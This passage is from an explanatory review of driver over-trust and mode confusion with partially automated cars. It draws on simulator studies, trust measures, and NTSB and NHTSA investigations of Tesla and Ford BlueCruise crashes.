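This is a strong association, but the drivers rated their trust after they knew what had happened. Someone who had just hit a bag without touching the wheel could easily explain it by saying they trusted the car, and someone who had swerved had reason to report doubts. Asking beforehand would have avoided this problem but might have alerted people to the test. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of cause. High trust also does not always prevent people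 from stepping in, since 25 drivers with high trust did not crash.

The drivers' explanations suggest that the 30 minutes of smooth driving influenced them more than the training did. Several mentioned how steadily the car had kept its lane and its following distance. One reasoned that because the car had braked for the lead vehicle throughout, it would also respond to an obstacle directly ahead, much like the drivers in Itoh's experiment who extended their trust from easy stops to hard ones.

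### Why an expectation delays action

*Great expectations*, by Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2018), offers a theory of how this might work, based on an idea from neuroscience called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and responds to errors in its predictions. A driver following a lorry expects its image to stay the same size. If the image grows, the driver can cancel the error by braking or accept that the gap is closing. Pipkorn and colleagues add that drivers who expect the car to brake will tolerate more growth before acting, because they think the car is about to cancel the error.

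A short calculation shows how much time this could cost. An object of width *w* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *w/d* in the driver's view. At a closing speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of:

w·v / d²

Suppose a driver reacts to a stopped car 100 metres ahead when steering by hand, but waits until the car's image is growing twice as fast when supervising the system. Because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, it doubles when the car is 71 metres away. At 30 m/s the driver reaches that point about a second later. Stopping takes 56 metres, which leaves half a second to move a foot to the brake.

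Pipkorn and colleagues also summarise a 2019 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and others that fits the theory. When the vehicle ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers who had been using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for other vehicles. But Victor and colleagues say that the theory remains to be tested as an explanation of their own results, and other explanations could account for some of the crashes:

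- **Looking without seeing.** People can point their eyes at something and not register it. Four of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment, and six of the 16 who crashed in the third, said they had not noticed the object before the lead car swerved, though their eyes had been on the road ahead when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues think that these drivers were paying attention but predicted wrongly. The later surprise reactions among those who crashed leave room for both.
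- **Earlier inattention.** In the last 5 seconds, 38% of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment had glanced away at least once, against 7% of those who did not crash. According to another analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half-hour drive. They may have had a poorer sense of the situation even though they were looking at the object at the end.
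- **Uncertainty about the role.** One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but did not know that he or she was supposed to act alone. Drivers like this one may have held back for fear of spoiling the test.

Drivers can also take back control late when they do not expect the car to act. In the Leeds simulator experiment, people braked or steered later at Level 2 than when driving by hand, although they knew the system would not respond to any hazard. Lee and colleagues found that most people driving by hand acted in anticipation of the hazard. Perhaps drivers who are not steering or controlling the speed have less reason to make small adjustments early. If so, over-trust adds to a delay that exists anyway, and correcting drivers' beliefs would remove only part of the total delay.

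### Drivers who have already met the limits

If expectations cause the delay, drivers who have often seen the system reach its limits should intervene sooner. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) tested this with 45 people, who each made five simulated city drives with a hands-free Level 2 system. The system handled everything for 22 people. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive, for example at a junction or in heavy rain, and issued a takeover request 4 seconds before switching off.

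Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning for every driver. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign or the construction barrier behind it, while the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier, and hard braking would have stopped the car in about 1 second.

| | No limits before | Regular limits before |
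|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's limits reacted significantly sooner. But the two groups took part in separate studies several months apart, and the group that experienced limits already trusted the system less before its first drive, so its members may have been more cautious from the start. Four of them still came dangerously close to the barrier, although they had taken over about 25 times in less than two weeks. Those takeovers all followed a warning, so these drivers might also have come to expect a warning whenever they needed to take over.

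### When the system is not on

Sometimes the driver waits for the system to act when it has already switched off. This is mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which driving mode the car is in. Drivers can easily cause it themselves, since a light press on the brake pedal switches off many Level 2 systems.

Drivers can respond late because of mode confusion, a mistake about which mode the system is in. It differs from over-trust because the driver may know exactly what the system can do when it is on. Suppose a driver correctly believes that cruise control will slow down behind a moving lorry but does not know that it is off. When the lorry slows, the driver waits for the car to brake and responds late, as an over-trusting driver would. Making the driver more sceptical of cruise control would not correct the mistake, because the driver needs to know that it is off.

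*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reviews evidence from real roads, including a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues in which 21 people drove a partially automated car on a public highway. Many accidentally switched the system off while using the car's controls, and some still believed it was driving when they were responsible for steering and speed. Drivers often discovered the mistake from the car's behaviour, such as its failure to slow down, rather than from the display. Some missed the change even though a sound accompanied it. The accidental switch-offs happened early in the drives, so practice may reduce them.

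Kim and colleagues studied 16 drivers on a highway near Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car. Three participants accidentally switched Level 2 off, six times in all, and did not understand why it had switched off. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

Five drivers also took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, where the instructions required them to hold it. These cases are harder to classify because the drivers may have thought they were in Level 3, which is mode confusion, or overrated Level 2, which is over-trust. In two of the 11 instances, drivers held their hands near the wheel, as if testing what the car could do. Kim and colleagues count all these cases as mode confusion because they use the term for any uncertainty about the driver's role, but this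 broad usage doesn't separate the two causes.

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, trace many of the same 16 drivers' errors to beliefs the drivers held before the drive. The errors occurred with both displays tested, including one redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 four times with the older display and seven times with the redesigned one. These numbers are far too small to show which display was better, but they suggest that clearer symbols alone do not remove the confusion.

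Mode errors and over-trust can also occur in the same drivers. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea?* reports both, along with complacency, from an on-road study of people using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. A driver who rarely checks the display because the car seems reliable will probably be slower to notice that the system has switched off.

### Takeover requests at Level 3

At Level 3 the driver does not have to work out whether the system will act, because a takeover request makes this clear. Pipkorn and colleagues predict that a warning before the lead car swerved would have made drivers respond earlier, but they did not test one. Even after a request, a driver who was watching a film has to look up, understand the traffic and take the controls. Over-trust can make this harder if drivers become too absorbed in something else, fall asleep, or assume the car will carry on for as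 long as they need.

The time drivers have to take back control depends on how early the car asks them to and how fast it is going. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car that makes the request 4 seconds before reaching a stopped car is 120 metres away, and the driver has 2.1 seconds before having to brake hard. A request 10 seconds ahead leaves 8.1 seconds. At 64 km/h, a 4-second warning would leave 2.9 seconds, because the car needs less distance to stop. In the AAA Foundation experiment, about a fifth of drivers took more than 4 seconds just to take the wheel, though that was at Level 2 and without advance warning.

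Pipkorn and colleagues cite work by Louw and others showing that the timing of a driver's response does not necessarily match its quality. A driver who grabs the wheel at once and swerves without checking the next lane may still cause a crash, while one who takes a second longer to look around may do better if there is time.

Trust seems to slow takeovers. *Do you trust me?* summarises earlier research in which people with higher trust took longer to take over or did nothing. Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who trust a Level 3 car may also spend more time on other tasks, which the system allows. The best evidence that trust causes the delay is still the German simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which drivers who had read an introduction meant to raise their trust took over later and crashed more often.

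*Do you trust me?* tested how drivers responded when their car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. An experimenter steered from the back seat so that the car seemed to drive itself. After a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when the car swerved, which the paper interprets as a sign of trust. But it did not measure trust with a questionnaire, and not intervening was reasonable if the car was already avoiding the hazard. Not intervening would be dangerous if the car failed to respond to the hazard, and drivers have little time to tell which is happening.

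Drivers may also misunderstand what happens after the request. Participants in the Gothenburg study understood that they had to take over, but three of the 16 were then unsure which mode they were in. Some had expected the car to return to Level 2, the mode they had used before Level 3, but it returned to manual driving. A driver who makes this mistake may respond promptly to the request and then fail to steer. All three cases followed a driver's first takeover request, so the confusion may fade with experience. Still, cars that switch between levels may be harder to learn. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Feldhütter and others in which drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when it offered only Level 2.

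A difficult takeover does not necessarily stop drivers' trust from growing. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 49 people used a more highly automated car on five consecutive days, and their trust rose over the week, even after an emergency handover. This increase could be reasonable if the car gave enough warning and the drivers coped, but it could also leave them less prepared for a shorter warning.

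One proposal is to warn drivers earlier if they trust the car too much. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) describes a method that could help a car recognise such drivers. Twenty people drove a simulated Level 3 car and occasionally rated their trust, workload and sense of risk. The method estimated each person's state of mind from these ratings, the traffic conditions and whether the person was using the automation. It was better than two simpler or more conventional methods at predicting whether the person would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later.

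Jeevanandam and Jain did not test whether longer warnings lead to better takeovers. Their simulated car never made a mistake, so leaving the automation on was never a sign of over-trust. To decide which drivers need a longer warning, a car would also have to compare the driver's trust with its own reliability on that stretch of road. It could not warn about a hazard it had failed to detect.

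## How over-trust is measured and what crash investigations show

Showing that a driver over-trusts a car requires knowing both what the driver expects of the system and what the system can do at that moment. On the road, hardly anyone knows both. Drivers know roughly what they expect but not the system's limits, since a driver who knew that the car would miss a stopped vehicle would no longer expect it to brake. The car cannot directly measure what the driver expects, and its sensors may have missed the hazard.

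According to *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, only a third party could recognise over-trust, such as the driver thinking back later or a monitoring system that estimates the driver's trust and predicts whether the automation can handle the situation. The paper's example is an early cruise control that cannot stop the car. A camera could watch the driver's foot as the vehicle ahead slows. If the foot stays away from the brake until cruise control is about to cut out, the driver may be expecting the car to finish the stop.

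This method could work for limits that the designers know in advance. It would not have helped in the 2024 Philadelphia crash, where the car's software did not recognise the stopped car as a threat. Asking drivers to think back has a different problem, because they already know how things turned out.

### Questionnaires, gaze and behaviour

Experiments are easier to interpret because researchers control what the car does and only need to find out what the driver expects. They can ask drivers, record where they look, or watch what they do.

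Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Beggiato and colleagues used it to track drivers' trust over ten drives with adaptive cruise control.

The score measures general trust, not what the driver expects in a particular situation. Suppose two drivers both average 6 and think their cruise control will brake for a stopped queue when they are travelling at 110 km/h. If only one of the cars does this, the driver of the other car is over-trusting, even though their scores are the same.

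Researchers also disagree about whether the negative statements measure a separate attitude, distrust, or just the low end of trust. Walker and colleagues suggest that distrust may appear to be a separate dimension because of the way people respond to negatively worded statements. They recommend measuring trust repeatedly, before and during use, and using a single question only when there is no alternative. The timing of the ratings also matters. The drivers on the Swedish test track, for example, rated their trust only after the staged emergency.

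More specific questions come closer to measuring over-trust. Singer and Jenness asked people whether the system would handle particular hazards and compared some of the answers with what it could do. But people asked about a construction worker in the lane may never have thought about that situation before, and may act on a different expectation when they encounter it on the road.

Eye tracking records where drivers look from second to second without interrupting them, but it does not show why they look there. A driver may look away because of trust, boredom or an urgent message. The Swedish experiments also showed that people can over-trust a car while looking straight at the hazard.

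Behaviour is what matters for safety, and researchers can observe it directly, but it depends on many things besides trust. A driver who brakes late may have expected the car to brake, failed to notice the hazard, or reacted slowly.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| General trust questionnaire | How much the driver says they trust the system | Whether the system deserves it, and what the driver expects in a given situation |
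| Questions about specific situations | Beliefs that researchers can check against the design | Whether the driver acts on those beliefs |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point | What the driver notices, and why the driver looks there |
| Reliance behaviour | What the driver leaves to the car | Whether a belief about the car is the reason |

Walker and colleagues advise combining measures, for instance a questionnaire with eye tracking. If a driver says that the car will brake for a stopped queue and keeps a foot away from the brake pedal when approaching one, but the car does not brake for stopped queues, it is reasonable to conclude that the driver over-trusts it. Even combined measures can miss expectations that form over months, because most studies have used simulators, with about two hours per participant on average.

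### The folk-model objection

Dekker and Hollnagel made a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), using complacency as their main example. They argued that such terms replace one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that nothing could prove explanations of this kind wrong, and that people stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to concentrate on performance and rely less on states of mind that they can only infer.

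Explaining a driver's failure to brake as complacency is circular if the only evidence of complacency is that the driver didn't brake. The same explanation would fit any crash in which a driver did nothing.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, situation awareness and mental workload. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiology and ratings, separately from how well people perform. They also argued that the concepts lead to predictions that can be proved wrong, and that telling the states apart is useful because they call for different remedies. For example, an overloaded driver needs less to do, while one who over-trusts the car needs better information about it.

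Over-trust is easier to establish in an experiment that changes one thing and then observes the result than after a single crash, when nobody measured the driver's trust beforehand. Körber and colleagues raised some people's trust with a written introduction and predicted that they would take back control later, a prediction that could have failed. Attributing a crash to over-trust should require some evidence of what the driver expected, apart from the crash itself. Few crash investigations have much evidence of this kind.

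### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove into the side of a lorry that was turning left across its path near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a road with a 65 mph limit. It passed under the lorry's trailer, which tore off the car's roof and killed the car's 40-year-old driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that both drivers had enough time and a clear enough view to prevent the crash.

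Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The driver always responded before the second, louder chime. At the car's speed, the software then in use could allow one to five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first warning.

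The system was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and did not react to this one. Under the instructions in the owner's manual, drivers were to use automatic steering only on motorways and similar roads with entrance and exit ramps, and to keep their hands on the wheel. The driver had used it on two roads that did not fit this description, and the car had not prevented him from doing so.

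The NTSB concluded that the car driver's pattern of use indicated over-reliance on Autopilot and a lack of understanding of its limits. It gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stay disengaged for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against.

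The evidence for over-reliance is strong, but over-trust is harder to establish, and the NTSB's findings leave room for other explanations. Investigators could not determine why the driver was inattentive, which is hard to reconcile with a probable cause that attributes the inattention to over-reliance. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but damage made the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. The NTSB also wrote that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it. He may well have over-trusted the car if he didn't know the guidance, but if he knew it and ignored it, he may simply have accepted the risk. He had eight speeding violations in about five years, which fits a general willingness to take risks but hardly proves one.

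The 25-second figure is also based on the driver's hands, not his eyes, and the NTSB itself called steering-wheel force a poor substitute for measuring engagement. *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system* nevertheless takes the figure to imply that he over-trusted the car's performance. That may be right, but his failure to hold the wheel is only indirect evidence of what he believed.

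A similar crash occurred nearly three years later in Delray Beach, Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot engaged struck a lorry that was crossing the road on 1 March 2019, killing the car's 50-year-old driver. The two crashes show that crossing lorries remained a danger to drivers using Autopilot, but they do not show whether the two drivers expected the same things of it.

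### The two BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Ford's cars recorded where their drivers were looking, so investigators had better evidence than at Williston. In San Antonio, a man was driving to a charging station at 75 mph (120 km/h) in hands-free mode when he hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. The car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, which would have displayed his route, and looked at the road for about one second in total.

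Yet during those last 5 seconds the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Its timer restarted whenever it detected even 0.2 seconds of looking at the road. A driver could therefore look away for just under 5 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road about 4% of the time without triggering an alert.

The Philadelphia driver, a 23-year-old woman, was travelling at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit just after three in the morning. She hit a car that had stopped behind a broken-down one, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. The system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the road throughout the last 5 seconds. But an image from the system's camera showed her holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a phone and that the system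 could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at something held in front of it. She had also been drinking, and a blood test found cannabis.

In both cases the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to over-reliance on hands-free mode. The evidence for this is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver had owned the car from new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, showed no signs of intoxication, and kept looking away after two warnings. But he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed by the NTSB. The public record doesn't show that anyone asked him whether he had expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and the phone could explain the crash whatever the driver believed about the car. She told police that it was in "auto drive" mode, which may hint at what she expected,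 but people also use loose names for systems they understand.

The NTSB also raises the possibility that drivers' expectations of the road played a part, since few people expect to find a stopped vehicle on a nearly empty motorway at night. In laboratory research it cites, people who briefly viewed driving scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A driver steering by hand who glanced up for 0.2 seconds might also have missed the Honda. Over-reliance could explain why the San Antonio driver looked up so briefly, and the rarity of stopped cars could help explain why he saw so little in that time.

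### Katy, Texas, 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight on where a residential street ended, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). It looked like the driver had trusted the car to make the turn.

According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

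The driver may have believed what he told police. He had switched the system on and may not have realised that he had overridden it, which would be a form of mode confusion. He may also have pressed the wrong pedal. The preliminary findings do not explain why he pressed the accelerator, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A driver who holds the accelerator down is not leaving the speed to the car, so over-reliance in the usual sense does not explain the car's high speed.

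Without the electronic record, the driver's account would have been the main evidence, and the crash might have been counted as another example of over-trust. Conversely, a driver who relied on a system may deny it. A car's record that a system was on also does not show that the system was controlling the speed.

### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla in late 2026

NHTSA, which can order recalls, has two large investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the agency stepped up an investigation covering 3.2 million cars, out of concern that the system may fail to detect problems or warn the driver in poor visibility. The agency opened the other investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025, and it covers 2.9 million cars. Newsday's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving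 feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) counts 58 such incidents, which led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

Both investigations are mainly about what the car does. The visibility investigation is more relevant to over-trust, because a driver who has come to expect a warning may rely on getting one in fog. An earlier action, the 2023 recall of about 2 million Teslas, was meant to make sure that drivers using Autopilot paid attention.

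In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act, citing 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. NBC News had identified the videos, 17 of which were from that year. They cannot show how common this is, since people tend to post and share unusual behaviour.

Newsday also reports that NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade of crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance or self-driving technology, including the one in Katy. More than a dozen of the crashes were fatal. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). They questioned how much the public can learn from partly redacted federal records.

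### Why crash reports cannot give a rate

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, but it can also cover those in which the driver had already overridden it. The reports therefore include crashes that happened during or shortly after use of a system, whatever the cause.

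Manufacturers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Its cars did not send it data that directly indicated a crash, such as an airbag going off. Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and for 11 of them the database does not show how the company found out. The NTSB considers NHTSA's data probably incomplete. The gaps may differ between manufacturers, so one whose cars automatically send crash data could look worse than one whose cars do not.

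Calculating a crash rate also requires knowing how many miles drivers covered with the system on. Thirty-five reports would imply a rate ten times higher if Ford drivers had covered a hundred million miles than if they had covered a billion. After Williston, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report the miles driven with such systems, but the 2021 order requires reports of crashes, not mileage.

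Even complete figures would give only a rate of crashes. To work out the role of over-trust, investigators would also need to know how many drivers who did not crash over-trusted their cars. Suppose that half the drivers in a set of crashes had over-trusted their cars. That could happen if a quarter of all drivers over-trust their cars and doing so triples their risk of a crash, or if half of all drivers do and it makes no difference to their risk. Crash reports alone therefore cannot show whether over-trust is a major cause of crashes or harmless.

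Hindsight also makes it harder to infer over-trust from crashes. After the Williston crash, 25 seconds of hands on the wheel looked like a warning sign, but other owners may have driven the same way that day and arrived safely. Investigators examine the trips that ended badly and look for what the driver did wrong, and most drivers on most trips do something that would look bad in a crash report. Crash investigations are much better at showing that something can happen. Whatever the drivers believed, the Williston investigation found that a driver could go nearly six minutes between alerts without the car detecting hands on the wheel, and the San Antonio investigation found that a monitoring system could classify a distracted driver as attentive.

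### Blaming the driver

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Police and prosecutors do assign fault. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the lorry driver at Williston for failing to yield. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence. The case had no trial date as of March 2026, according to the Long Island newspaper Newsday.

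The public tends to blame the driver, even when the driver had little chance to prevent the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people each read one of five versions of an invented crash. In every version, a partially automated car had driven well for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over at once, which the driver failed to do. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention, choosing a podcast or reading the news on the car's screen, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

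Participants rated the driver's awareness of the situation and ability to take over, and then how responsible the driver, the car and its manufacturer were, all on 100-point scales. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness than attentive ones, and lower on ability too, but still blamed them about 10 points more. They held the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Whether the driver had chosen to do something else or had started daydreaming made no detectable difference.

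Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because long periods of supervision make people less able to respond and responsibility should fall along with ability. One objection is that a driver who puts on a podcast has partly caused that inability, as a drunk driver has. This objection is weaker for a driver who daydreams, and it does not apply to one who was paying attention and still had too little time.

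In its findings on Williston and Philadelphia, the NTSB cited over-reliance but also named features of the car's design as contributing causes. Readers inclined to blame the driver may still take "over-reliance" as a verdict on the driver alone. In the vignette study, participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings held the driver less responsible, so information about the design might change some people's minds. The study did not test this, and its participants judged a short story about an invented crash. Jurors who hear days of evidence about a real crash may give more weight to what the driver could have done.
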